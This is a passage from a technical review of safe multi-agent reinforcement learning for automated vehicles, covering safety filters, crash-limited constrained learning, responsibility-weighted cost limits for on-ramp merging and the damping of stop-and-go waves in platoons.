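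In a simulated three-lane motorway, vehicles with the mapping took no unsafe actions at any traffic density. Vehicles trained using MADDPG with only a collision penalty took between about 4,400 and 243,000 unsafe actions per episode. The mapped vehicles also earned a reward of about 1,940 per episode, compared with 7 for the MADDPG vehicles. Most of that difference arose because collisions ended the MADDPG episodes within about five seconds, while the mapped vehicles drove for half an hour. In dense traffic, the mapped vehicles did no better than vehicles following a standard car-following model.

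The merging supervisor of Chen and colleagues adds an order of priority. It checks one vehicle at a time because checking all joint actions would take too long. Vehicles on the ramp come before those on the mainline, and a vehicle's priority rises as it nears the end of the ramp or gets closer to the vehicle in front. The supervisor predicts each vehicle's path several steps ahead, using standard models for the human drivers. If it finds a conflict, it replaces the vehicle's action with the one that has the largest safety margin. Lower-priority vehicles then have to accommodate that action.

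The length of the prediction made a large difference in dense traffic, where each step lasts 0.2 seconds:

| Steps predicted | Collision rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.16 | 21.7 m/s |
| 3 | 0.14 | 22.5 m/s |
| 6 | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| 8 | 0 | 22.7 m/s |
| 10 | 0.03 | 22.5 m/s |
| 14 | 0.05 | 21.8 m/s |

If the prediction is too short, a vehicle can end up in a position with no safe action left, but errors about what the human drivers will do accumulate as the prediction gets longer. Even the best setting doesn't cover a full stop, since a vehicle that brakes from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² is still moving at about 15 m/s after eight steps. The tests covered at most 90 episodes at each setting, so the true collision rate could be around 3% even where no collisions occurred.

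| | Priority supervisor | Safe action mapping | Backup-Horizon CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How far it checks** | A fixed number of steps | Until the vehicle stops or changes action | Until every vehicle has stopped |
| **Correction** | The action with the largest margin | Another manoeuvre | The nearest safe acceleration and steering |
| **If it finds no safe alternative** | The least dangerous action | Emergency stop | A planned stop already known to be safe |
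| **Other road users in the tests** | Simulated human drivers | Simulated human drivers | None |

The Backup-Horizon CBF offers the strongest guarantee, but only where every vehicle is connected. In mixed traffic, a team would have to either accept a weaker check or assume that human drivers may brake, accelerate or turn in any way their vehicles physically allow. That assumption would require much larger gaps between vehicles.

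### Do filters hold back learning?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering a vehicle's actions need not reduce its final performance. This addresses the main objection to filters, that a vehicle cannot learn from actions it never takes. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which steps in only when an action would lead to a state from which safety could not be guaranteed. If a learner trains with this filter and keeps it afterwards, the best policy it can learn performs as well as the best policy that never violates safety.

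In experiments, a simulated robot car had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting obstacles or walls. A filter that simulated a stop before accepting each action prevented every safety violation, and the car's final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners. On the circular track, the car also learned faster because it wasted less time on crashes.

This proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, but a vehicle's environment changes as its partners learn. It also covers only the best policy available, and does not guarantee that the vehicles will explore enough to find it. In addition, a real filter is usually stricter than a perfect one. If a filter never lets a ramp vehicle start to merge until a gap is fully open, the vehicles cannot discover that one could make room while the other merges.

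A well-designed filter can even make vehicles less likely to learn overly cautious behavior. In the merging game, relative overgeneralization occurred because a clash of plans lost the vehicles 50 points. Suppose a filter turns every clash into both vehicles slowing down, which earns 2 points. With a partner that acts at random, going first would then average 4.7 points, while slowing down would still earn 2, so the vehicles would have a reason to keep trying the cooperative plan.

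Filters can also weaken the learning signal. If the follower with a 29-metre gap proposes to accelerate at 1, 2 or 3 m/s², the filter changes all three proposals to zero. The results are identical, so the policy cannot learn which proposal was closest to being safe. Xu and colleagues therefore deduct a small penalty in proportion to the size of each correction:

$$\text{penalty} = 3\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a-a_{\text{proposed}}|}{v_{\max}}+\frac{|\omega-\omega_{\text{proposed}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right)$$

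Here $a$ is acceleration, $\omega$ is the steering rate, $\Delta t$ is the step length, and $v_{\max}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are the maximum speed and steering angle. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty for using the filter improved training. The penalty should not be too large, however; in the merging game, more than 8 points per clash would make slowing down the better choice again.

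The policy may also come to rely on the filter, and how a team records corrected actions affects this. Han, Zhou and colleagues store the action that the vehicle carried out, as do Chen and colleagues. A learner that estimates values then gets no evidence about the action it proposed, and may keep overrating it. Xu and colleagues store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns the consequences of its own proposals.

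The vehicles' policies became less reliant on the filter during fine-tuning. Collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre in tests with the filter off, and the share of actions the filter changed when it was on fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. The number of vehicles finishing per second rose from 0.86 to 1.02 in the unfiltered tests, so they did not become safer by standing still. But every run with a filter also used the penalty, so these results cannot show whether the filter alone would have had the same effect.

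Researchers can measure how much a policy relies on a safety filter without letting the filter intervene. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected each action but let the vehicles carry out the original. In simulations of small model cars at an intersection, the best policy trained with a CBF reward needed a correction of 1.3% on the paper's measure. The best policy trained with a reward based on time to collision needed 1.9%, and the best trained with a reward based on distance needed 10.0%.

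Standoffs are harder to rule out, because two vehicles can wait for each other forever without violating any safety condition. Xu and colleagues report that all 1,264 controlled vehicles reached their goals, so no permanent standoff occurred in that test. But traffic slowed when the filter was too cautious, with 1.02 vehicles finishing per second at $\lambda$ = 0.1, compared with 1.20 at the tuned setting. A priority order like that of Chen and colleagues helps decide which vehicle goes first, but the reward must also penalize waiting enough that one of them moves.

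### Warning signs

A low crash rate during filtered training says little about the policy, because the filter may be doing most of the work. Engineers should also look for these signs:

- **The intervention rate does not fall.** The policy is not learning from the corrections. The penalty may be too small, or the records may contain only the corrected actions.
- **Interventions fall, but so does the number of completed merges.** The vehicles may be avoiding the filter by avoiding the manoeuvre.
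- **Crashes with the filter off stay frequent.** This test belongs in the simulator. If the rate hardly changes during training, the policy depends on the filter.
- **Vehicles alternate between accelerating and braking.** Oh and colleagues describe this "chattering" in policies that don't take account of the filter and keep proposing actions it rejects. Yan and colleagues warn of similar jumps when control switches between a learned policy and a different kind of controller.
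- **The filter sometimes finds no safe action.** Even if no crash follows, the guarantee has failed. The look-ahead may be too short, or the vehicles may have started in a state from which they could not stop.
- **Most interventions happen in one place.** If they cluster at the end of the ramp, the filter may be too strict for a normal merge, or the vehicles may need more practice there.
- **A filtered vehicle crashes.** If the filter's calculations were correct, one of its assumptions was wrong. Engineers should compare the predicted and actual braking, positions and message delays before they continue training.

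## Limiting expected harm over a whole training run

A safety filter has to check every action in advance, which is difficult when human drivers share the road. Constrained learning limits average harm instead. Engineers assign a score to harm, such as 1 for each crash, and set a limit on the average total per episode. Training then searches for the highest-reward policy that stays within the limit.

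### A price that follows the crash rate

Constrained learning solves the problem

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward per episode, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit. Many algorithms turn the limit into a price. They maximise $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the number of reward points that one crash costs, and they adjust this price after every batch of episodes. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the usual update:

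$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.02 crashes per episode, the step size $\eta$ is 50 and the multiplier is 10. If a batch of 100 episodes contains five crashes, the rate is 0.05 and the multiplier rises by 50 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 1.5, to 11.5. If the next batch contains one crash, the rate is 0.01 and the multiplier falls by 0.5, to 11.

The multiplier $\lambda$ changes which actions the vehicles learn to prefer. A second critic estimates future cost, and the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times an action's extra cost from its extra reward. For example, an action that earns 2 points more than expected but adds 0.19 expected crashes is just worth taking when $\lambda$ is 10, but not when it is 11.5.

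The multiplier also responds to random variation in the number of crashes. If the true crash rate is exactly 0.02, about one in eight batches of 100 episodes contains no crashes, and about one in 20 contains five or more. Larger batches or a smaller step size make the multiplier steadier but slower to react.

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that engineers must define the risk by hand and that limiting it does not guide the vehicle towards a safer action. In their method, a single car gets advice from an expert program whenever it is uncertain about the situation or the outcome of its action. This raised its success rate at simulated intersections by 5–7%.

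### Why a limit on the average suits simulation

A limit of 0.02 crashes per episode permits 400 crashes in a training run of 20,000 episodes. The real number is likely to be higher, because inexperienced vehicles crash often and the multiplier takes time to rise. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts limits on expected cost with hard conditions that hold at every moment. Only such hard conditions could justify letting vehicles explore near people.

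In a simulator, the permitted crashes are useful experience. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that nobody can gather experience of failure on public roads, and that records of competent driving contain little of it. They stage failures in simulation, using half-trained drivers and scripted disturbances, while an expert program records what the car should have done at each moment. This record is useful because a car that learns only from its own crashes finds out that it made a mistake, but not what the right action was.

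### Fixed penalties and vehicles that never merge

A fixed crash penalty is a multiplier that never changes, and it is hard to find one value that suits all of training. Suppose an attempt to merge earns 10 points before any crash penalty, staying on the ramp earns nothing, and inexperienced vehicles crash in 5% of attempts. With a penalty of 300, an attempt is worth 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5 points, so the vehicles learn to stay on the ramp. Practice might have cut the crash risk to 1% and made an attempt worth 7 points, but vehicles that never merge get no practice. A penalty of 100 would keep them merging but would also make any attempt with a crash risk below 10% worthwhile.

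A limit can get the vehicles moving again. With a limit of 0.02 and a step size of 50, the multiplier falls by 1 after every batch in which nobody merges and nobody crashes. If it starts at 300, it reaches 200 after 100 batches, and below 200 the vehicles do better by merging than by waiting. While the crash risk per attempt remains at 5%, the multiplier rises by 1.5 in each batch of merging and falls by 1 in each batch of waiting, so it stays near 200 and the vehicles merge about 40% of the time. Once the risk falls to 2%, they can merge every time.

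Vehicles can therefore meet a limit on expected harm by attempting fewer maneuvers as well as by driving better. Lowering the penalty on harm also has no effect on a policy that has stopped trying to merge, so constrained learning still needs exploration.

Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit gives vehicles no incentive to become safer than it requires. If the crash rate stays at 0.01, below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero, and a crash then reduces the vehicles' return only by the reward they would have earned afterwards. Adding a small fixed penalty would preserve some incentive to reduce crashes further.

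### One limit per vehicle or one for the team

Constrained learning for several vehicles can use a separate limit for each vehicle or one for the whole team. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. It divides the team's limit by the number of agents to make the limits equivalent in size, so a team limit of 0.02 for eight vehicles becomes 0.0025 for each.

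A fleet can still meet the team limit while one vehicle exceeds its individual limit. If the vehicle on the ramp averages 0.01 crashes per episode and the other seven have none, the fleet uses only half of its team limit, but the ramp vehicle has four times as many crashes as its own limit allows. A team limit lets the fleet accept more risk where the driving is hardest. Individual limits prevent one vehicle from using up the whole fleet's allowance. They also let each vehicle learn its own multiplier and cost critic from local information, whereas a team critic has to process the observations and actions of the whole fleet, which becomes harder as the fleet grows.

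Aydeniz and colleagues also bound how much the team's cost can rise when the policies change from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J_C(\bar\pi)\le J_C(\pi)+L+\nu\sum_i D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi_i,\bar\pi_i),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted change in cost, the sum measures how far each agent's policy has moved, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later costs, and $A_C$ is how much an action's cost differs from the average. Every agent's change adds to the sum, so the bound can be looser when a fleet updates all its policies at once. It is too loose to enforce a crash limit directly. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and a largest $A_C$ of 1, $\nu$ is 360, so eight vehicles whose policies each move by only 0.001 add 2.9 to the bound. In practice, the algorithm clips its policy updates instead, as PPO does.

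When a limit applies to the whole team, the total cost measures how much harm occurred but not whose actions caused it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle, where one should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the worst violation of the episode, then divides the cost in proportion. If the effects are 6, 3 and 1, the robots are assigned 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost. The multiplier still responds to the team's total cost.

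In a simulated version with one obstacle, robots trained without a limit delivered the load in 76% of episodes, but in only 9% without touching the obstacle. The contact-free delivery rate was 7% with a standard multiplier method using a shared cost, and 36% with SafeDiSTL. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate fell to 3.5%, slightly above the standard method's 2.2%.

Zheng and colleagues also simulated seven city regions with a limit on traffic in the central one. SafeDiSTL and the standard multiplier method kept overcrowding similarly rare, but SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as controllers without a limit, while the multiplier method completed 43%. The two methods differ in how they define the cost as well as how they divide it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing it. SafeDiSTL also measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot that was already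 pushing the load away from the obstacle could bear a large share of the cost.

### Entropic exploration under a limit

Early crashes can drive the multiplier so high that agents stop exploring before they have learned to cooperate. In some of Aydeniz and colleagues' tests, agents under a standard cost limit learned to stay still to avoid collisions, and so failed at the task. Their remedy, entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent learning (E2C, published in December 2024), rewards agents for observations that differ from earlier ones in the episode.

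An entropy bonus on the policy works against the cost limit because it rewards unpredictable actions even when another vehicle is close. A vehicle can earn E2C's bonus, however, with a steady manoeuvre that leads somewhere new.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested E2C on six kinds of task, with ten runs per method. In the first, 6 to 10 simulated rovers had to gather in groups around points of interest and received a reward only at the end of the episode. E2C earned about as much reward as multi-agent PPO without a limit, with half the collision cost. In the hardest version, with ten rovers and groups of four, a team limit led to higher rewards than individual limits. With a very strict limit of 2, agents with an entropy bonus on their policies did worst, because they kept exceeding the limit and their multipliers kept growing. Agents with no exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions than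 E2C's but performed much worse.

Three other tasks added an opponent that was also learning. In one, E2C with a team limit reached its best performance in about half the steps the standard methods needed. In the other two, a team limit and a limit on each agent gave similar results. In the last two tasks, several agents controlled the joints of one simulated robot, and E2C again earned more reward at lower cost than the standard methods.

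None of these tasks involves driving, and most of the limits are far looser than would be acceptable on a road. The rover teams were allowed a collision cost of 20 to 75 per 80-step episode. The results support seeking out new situations under a cost limit, but they don't show that the method works when the limit is two crashes in 100 episodes.

Later work has refined the exploration more than the cost limit. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, by three of the researchers behind E2C, compares how well each agent's new and previous observations fit with what its teammates observe, but it sets no cost limit. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* gives exploration a budget that adapts to how well the team can still do its task, which protects the team's performance rather than its safety. A budget of zero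 stopped exploration, and a budget fixed at the maximum disrupted coordination.

### Optimism and pessimism about unknown outcomes

An optimistic learner tries actions it has rarely taken because it assumes they may turn out well, while a pessimistic learner avoids them until it has better evidence.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, combine optimism with a cost limit for a single car. Their method, COX-Q, trains several critics and uses disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. It shifts the car's action in the direction that most increases an optimistic estimate of reward. If the expected cost already exceeds the limit, the shift must also not raise an optimistic estimate of cost. COX-Q then uses the average cost estimate to set the size of the shift. For example, if the limit is 10, the expected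 cost is 8 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q applies half the shift.

The table compares COX-Q with CAL, which estimates harm cautiously, and ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting harm during training. Li and colleagues tested each policy in 2,000 simulated runs per scenario. A timeout means the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Collisions and road departures in training |
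|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many accidents as ORAC during training, and it rarely ran out of time afterwards. ORAC took the most risks in training, yet its car failed to finish 44% of the overtaking runs. Li and colleagues trained each method only once here, so small differences may be due to chance.

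COX-Q exceeded its cost limit in these scenarios. The limit was 0.01 and a collision cost 10. The car collided or left the road in about 5% of overtaking tests, for an average cost of about 0.5. Li and colleagues chose an almost unattainable limit so that training would always push the car to reduce its cost. In separate navigation tasks with rare costs, the critics underestimated the cost early in training and the robots exceeded their limits. Li and colleagues conclude that these underestimates were a bigger problem than the way the robots explored. The same problem arises when a fleet is trained under a crash limit, because the critic has few crashes to learn from and the policy favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

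Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, take the pessimistic approach. Each vehicle learns a model that predicts how traffic will respond to its actions. It also considers every other model close enough to the best-fitting one, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them:

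$$\tilde\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T\in M} V_{T,\pi}$$

Here $M$ is the set of plausible models and $V_{T,\pi}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $T$ is right. Suppose entering a gap earns 10 under the best-fitting model and −5 under the worst plausible one, while waiting earns 4 and 3 respectively. A vehicle that plans with the best-fitting model enters the gap, and a pessimistic one waits.

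Wen and colleagues simulated eight connected vehicles and some human-driven ones on a 480-metre figure-eight track with an unsignalled crossing. Vehicles within 100 metres of each other shared their data. After only 20 episodes of up to 1,500 steps, the connected vehicles covered more distance than vehicles trained with five other learning methods, but less than vehicles using a conventional car-following rule. The method sets no limit on expected harm. It deducts a fixed 7.5 points from the reward whenever another vehicle is within emergency braking range. Wen and colleagues reported distance travelled but not crashes.

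Pessimism makes sense when a team cannot collect more data, or when a wrong guess would be dangerous. In a simulator, it can keep a vehicle from ever learning that a gap is safe, so optimism with a limit on expected harm is better for training there. Before release, a team can favour caution by choosing actions based on their worst predicted outcomes, as Abouelazm and colleagues do.

### CARGO and avoidable risk

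CARGO, which Teng and colleagues published in November 2026, sets a cost limit for each vehicle and works out which vehicle could have avoided the risk. The cost combines crashes with close approaches. Before weighting, each step with a time to collision of four seconds adds 0.25, and each step at one second adds 1. A vehicle incurs this cost even if another vehicle caused the danger, for example by cutting in ahead of it.

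To assign responsibility, CARGO considers each of the five actions that a vehicle could have taken. A generative model produces eight versions of the next second for that vehicle and for those it influences, and CARGO averages the two with the highest cost. The result is the action's risk, $\rho(a)$. CARGO then constructs a safer version of the vehicle's policy:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\rho(a)}$$

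The vehicle is responsible for the risk of its actual action minus the average risk under this safer policy, or for nothing if that difference is negative. Suppose a ramp vehicle is equally likely to merge at once, with a risk of 4, or to wait, with a risk of 1. The safer policy waits 95% of the time and has an average risk of 1.14. If the vehicle merges, it is responsible for 4 − 1.14 = 2.86. If every available action had a risk of 4, it would be responsible for nothing.

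Vehicles with more responsibility must reduce their risk more. With Teng and colleagues' settings, the required reduction is 1 for a vehicle whose responsibility averages 1 over an episode, and 1.5 for one whose responsibility averages 3. CARGO caps the required reduction at half of what a single update could achieve.

A multiplier responds after the cost has exceeded the limit. CARGO checks each new policy before adopting it:

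1. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward within a small distance of the current one.
2. It estimates each vehicle's cost under that policy and adds 5 in case the estimate is too low. It accepts the policy if every total is at most 70, which leaves a reserve of 5 below the limit of 75.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest policy that meets the cost limits and the required reductions in risk. If it finds none, it tries smaller reductions, down to an eighth of the original.
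4. If that fails too, it applies the cost limits alone. If no policy passes, it keeps the current one.

The check uses learned cost estimates, so a dangerous policy can pass it. Keeping the current policy does not guarantee safety either, because that policy may already exceed the limit.

CARGO also rewards vehicles for helping one another. If a mainline vehicle slows down and this doubles the probability that the ramp vehicle merges, its influence is log 2, or 0.69. If merging is worth 2 points more to the team than the ramp vehicle's average action, the mainline vehicle earns 1.39 points.

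Teng and colleagues tested CARGO at three traffic densities, with three random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. In light traffic, CARGO had 6 crashes in 300 episodes, and the best competing method had 7. The gap was larger in medium traffic (8 crashes against 17) and in dense traffic (14 against 32). The table gives more detail for dense traffic, which had four or five CAVs and as many human-driven vehicles. Its last column leaves out episodes that ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge.

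| Method in dense traffic | Success | Crash | Neither | Average speed | Crashes among decided episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% | 22.0 m/s | 13% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% | 21.8 m/s | 71% |
| Safe-MAA2C | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% | 21.1 m/s | 37% |
| CARGO without the reward for helping | 2.3% | 19.3% | 78.3% | 20.5 m/s | 89% |
| CARGO with equal responsibility | 13.0% | 6.7% | 80.3% | 13.9 m/s | 34% |
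| CARGO without responsibility or the update check | 11.0% | 14.3% | 74.7% | 17.4 m/s | 57% |

Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, had the highest success rate among the competing methods but crashed in almost half of all episodes. Safe-MAA2C, from Chen and colleagues' merging study, had the lowest crash rate among them.

Removing parts of CARGO shows how much it depends on cooperation. Without the reward for helping, almost no episodes succeeded and crashes quadrupled, even though the cost limits stayed in place. When every vehicle bore equal responsibility, crashes rose only slightly, but average speed fell by more than a third and the success rate by more than half.

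Teng and colleagues also tested CARGO in light traffic with a multiplier in place of its update check. The crash rate rose from 2% to 23%, compared with 8% for the version that had neither responsibility nor an update check. The multiplier probably did worse than no limit because it was badly tuned or had not settled, so this result is weak evidence about multipliers in general.

### When few crashes mean few merges

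A fleet that never merged would meet any limit on merging crashes, so engineers have to consider CARGO's low crash rate in dense traffic together with its unfinished merges. Nearly two-thirds of episodes in dense traffic ended with the merge unfinished. Among the rest, about one in eight ended in a crash, compared with one in 45 in light traffic.

In dense traffic, however, CARGO had fewer crashes than Safe-MAA2C and also left fewer episodes unfinished, so inaction does not explain its lead. An unfinished merge is not necessarily safe, because a vehicle that stops at the end of a real ramp can cause a collision behind it or prompt a human driver to take a risk.

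A team can discourage inaction by treating it as a second cost with its own limit and multiplier. Suppose it permits unfinished merges in 10% of episodes. At CARGO's rate of 64% in dense traffic, a step size of 50 would raise the second multiplier by 27 after each batch, so the penalty for waiting would grow quickly. If the vehicles began to force their way in, the crash multiplier would rise in turn. If both multipliers keep rising, the vehicles cannot yet meet both limits. The team should then go back to lighter traffic or change how the vehicles explore, because the vehicles will not learn a manoeuvre they have never found just because the penalties are larger.

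## Training platoons that damp speed waves

When one vehicle in a lane slows down and recovers, the vehicle behind it does the same a moment later. The line of vehicles has string stability if each vehicle's disturbance is smaller than that of the vehicle ahead, so that the ratio of the second to the first stays below 1 all the way down the line.

The ratios multiply, so small differences matter. After passing through 20 vehicles, a 2 m/s dip in speed becomes

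$$2\times1.05^{20}\approx5.3\ \text{m/s}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\times0.95^{20}\approx0.7\ \text{m/s}$$

At a ratio of 1.05, traffic moving at 5 m/s would come to a standstill. Yet the first follower slows by 2.1 m/s in one case and 1.9 m/s in the other, a difference the people in the car would hardly notice.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, calculate the ratio from speed records. They subtract a moving average from each vehicle's speed, which leaves the fluctuation $\tilde v$, and then compare a vehicle $i$ with any vehicle $j$ ahead of it:

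$$A_{j\to i}=\frac{\lVert\tilde v_i\rVert}{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares. The paper also calculates the ratio separately for each frequency, because a line of vehicles can damp quick fluctuations while amplifying slow ones. It cites road tests in which some production adaptive cruise control systems, which hold a set speed or a set gap, amplified disturbances for the traffic behind them.

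### Growing waves and shrinking gaps

Suppose the vehicle in front suddenly slows by $\Delta v$. The follower reacts after $t$ seconds and then brakes at a rate $b$. Before the two speeds match, the gap shrinks by

$$\Delta v\,t+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2b}$$

If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², a 2 m/s drop in the speed of the car ahead shortens the gap by 3 metres, and a 5.3 m/s drop shortens it by about 12. At 12.5 m/s with 1.2 seconds of headway, each gap is 15 metres, so a driver at the back would have less than 3 metres left after the larger drop. Braking harder would protect that driver but pass a sharper disturbance to the next one.

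The danger is greatest far behind the vehicle that started the wave. If an algorithm rewards each vehicle only for its own safety and comfort, vehicles near the front gain little reward from damping waves for those behind. In *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained one automated vehicle on recorded stop-and-go driving, with a human-driven vehicle ahead and several behind. The learned control reduced the automated vehicle's speed oscillation by 54% and its followers' by 8–28%. The researchers suggest that automated vehicles can stabilise traffic if they behave slightly altruistically.

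### What a controller cannot learn in smooth traffic

A controller trained only at steady speeds has no data on how it responds to a braking wave. The same problem arises in adaptive control, where a controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while running it. Engineers in that field require persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough for the controller to estimate those properties.

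Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Longitudinal Platooning Design Based On Concurrent Learning*, study a platoon in which each vehicle has one unknown property. This is the time constant $\tau$, which sets how quickly the powertrain delivers the acceleration that the controller requests:

$$\tau\,\dot a=-a+u$$

Here $a$ is the actual acceleration, $\dot a$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the requested acceleration. At constant speed all three are zero, so any value of $\tau$ fits the data. Braking data can distinguish between values of $\tau$, because a tenth of a second after a request for 1 m/s² of braking, a vehicle with a time constant of 0.05 seconds brakes at 0.86 m/s², and one with a time constant of 0.3 seconds brakes at 0.28 m/s².

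The simulation had four followers with time constants between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds. One controller wrongly assumed 0.15 seconds for every vehicle, and two adaptive controllers estimated the values as they drove. When the leader held a constant speed, the spacing errors disappeared with all three controllers, so this test alone would not have revealed the first controller's fault. When the leader's acceleration varied in cycles of 13 and 63 seconds, the errors persisted with the first controller and disappeared with the adaptive ones.

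During training, exploration has to supply the missing variation. On a road, however, nobody wants a platoon to keep braking and accelerating just so that its controllers can learn. Concurrent learning relaxes the requirement by using recorded data alongside current data. Wen and colleagues update their estimate $\hat\tau$ according to

$$\dot{\hat\tau}=-\gamma_1\,e\,\phi-\gamma_2\sum_j\phi_j\,\bar\varepsilon_j$$

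where $e$ is a weighted tracking error, $\phi$ is the rate at which the controller wants acceleration to change, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are learning rates. The second term uses stored moments $j$, with $\bar\varepsilon_j$ measuring how far the vehicle's motion differed from the intended motion. When the platoon cruises, $\phi$ is zero and the first term stops contributing. The second continues to correct the estimate as long as at least one stored $\phi_j$ is not zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a single such sample is enough for the estimate to converge. In the simulation, its error was 4%, compared with 11% for the standard adaptive method.

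One sample is enough only because there is one unknown. A neural network has thousands of parameters, and its response to gentle braking may be a poor guide to its response to hard braking. A team training such a network should still keep recordings of many different waves in its training data, so that hours of smooth driving do not dominate the data. Recordings of how a vehicle's own brakes and engine respond stay useful throughout training, unlike recordings of partners that are still learning.

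### Choosing the disturbances

A simple controller shows why the choice of training waves matters. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to

$$a=k_p\,(g-hv)+k_v\,(v_{\text{front}}-v)$$

where $g$ is the gap, $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $h$ is the desired headway. For small waves with a period of $T$ seconds, and with $\omega=2\pi/T$, the ratio between successive vehicles is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k_p^2+k_v^2\omega^2}{(k_p-\omega^2)^2+(k_v+hk_p)^2\omega^2}}$$

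The table gives results for $k_p$ = 0.1, $k_v$ = 0.3 and $h$ = 1.2 seconds. The third column shows the ratio when the controller acts on measurements that are one second old.

| Wave period | Ratio without delay | Ratio with one-second delay | A 2 m/s wave after 20 vehicles, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.25 | 0.37 | Almost nothing |
| 10 s | 0.54 | 0.96 | Almost nothing |
| 20 s | 1.04 | 1.35 | 4.5 m/s |
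| 30 s | 1.13 | 1.21 | 24 m/s, enough to stop most traffic |
| 60 s | 1.06 | 1.06 | 5.9 m/s |

With no delay, this controller damps every wave shorter than about 19 seconds and amplifies every longer one. A team that trained and tested it only with quick changes of speed would conclude that it damps waves very well. For this controller, reacting more strongly to relative speed fixes the problem. With no delay, the ratio never exceeds 1 if $h^2k_p+2hk_v\ge2$, and raising $k_v$ to 0.8 meets this condition.

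Random noise at each step rarely produces a large, slow wave. Suppose the leader's acceleration receives fresh noise five times a second, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The random changes mostly cancel, so after 15 seconds the speed has typically changed by only 1.7 m/s. A severe 30-second wave might slow traffic by 10 m/s in those 15 seconds, and the noise has only about a four-in-a-billion chance of producing a drop that large. Better options are to make the leader brake for several seconds, follow a smooth wave with a randomly chosen period, or repeat a recorded stop-and-go drive.

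The size of each wave should suit its period. If speed swings 5 m/s above and below the average, the peak acceleration is about 1 m/s² for a 30-second period but 6.3 m/s² for a five-second period, which requires emergency braking. Training should include some waves that push vehicles to their braking limits, because a ratio measured with small waves may not hold at those limits. Delays should also vary over the range measured in the real vehicles and their radio links.

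Amplification is easier to detect in long platoons. If each follower amplifies a disturbance by 5%, the disturbance grows by 10% over two followers, which measurement noise can hide, and by 165% over 20. Episodes must also last long enough for a wave to pass through the whole platoon. For example, the 20-second episodes in Chen and colleagues' merging simulator were too short to contain a 30-second wave. Like near misses, waves become rarer as the vehicles improve, so the simulator should keep creating them.

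In mixed traffic, the simulated human drivers must also pass waves on realistically. Wang and colleagues' model predicts the next three seconds of driving for a line of five vehicles, and its training penalises predicted disturbances that grow. Growing disturbances appeared in 0.65% of its predictions on one set of highway recordings and in about 4% on two American highways not used in training. But real drivers often amplify waves, so a simulator that used this model might give vehicles too few growing waves to practise on. Three-second predictions are also too short to show what happens to a 30-second wave.

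### Learning who joins a platoon and which gear to use

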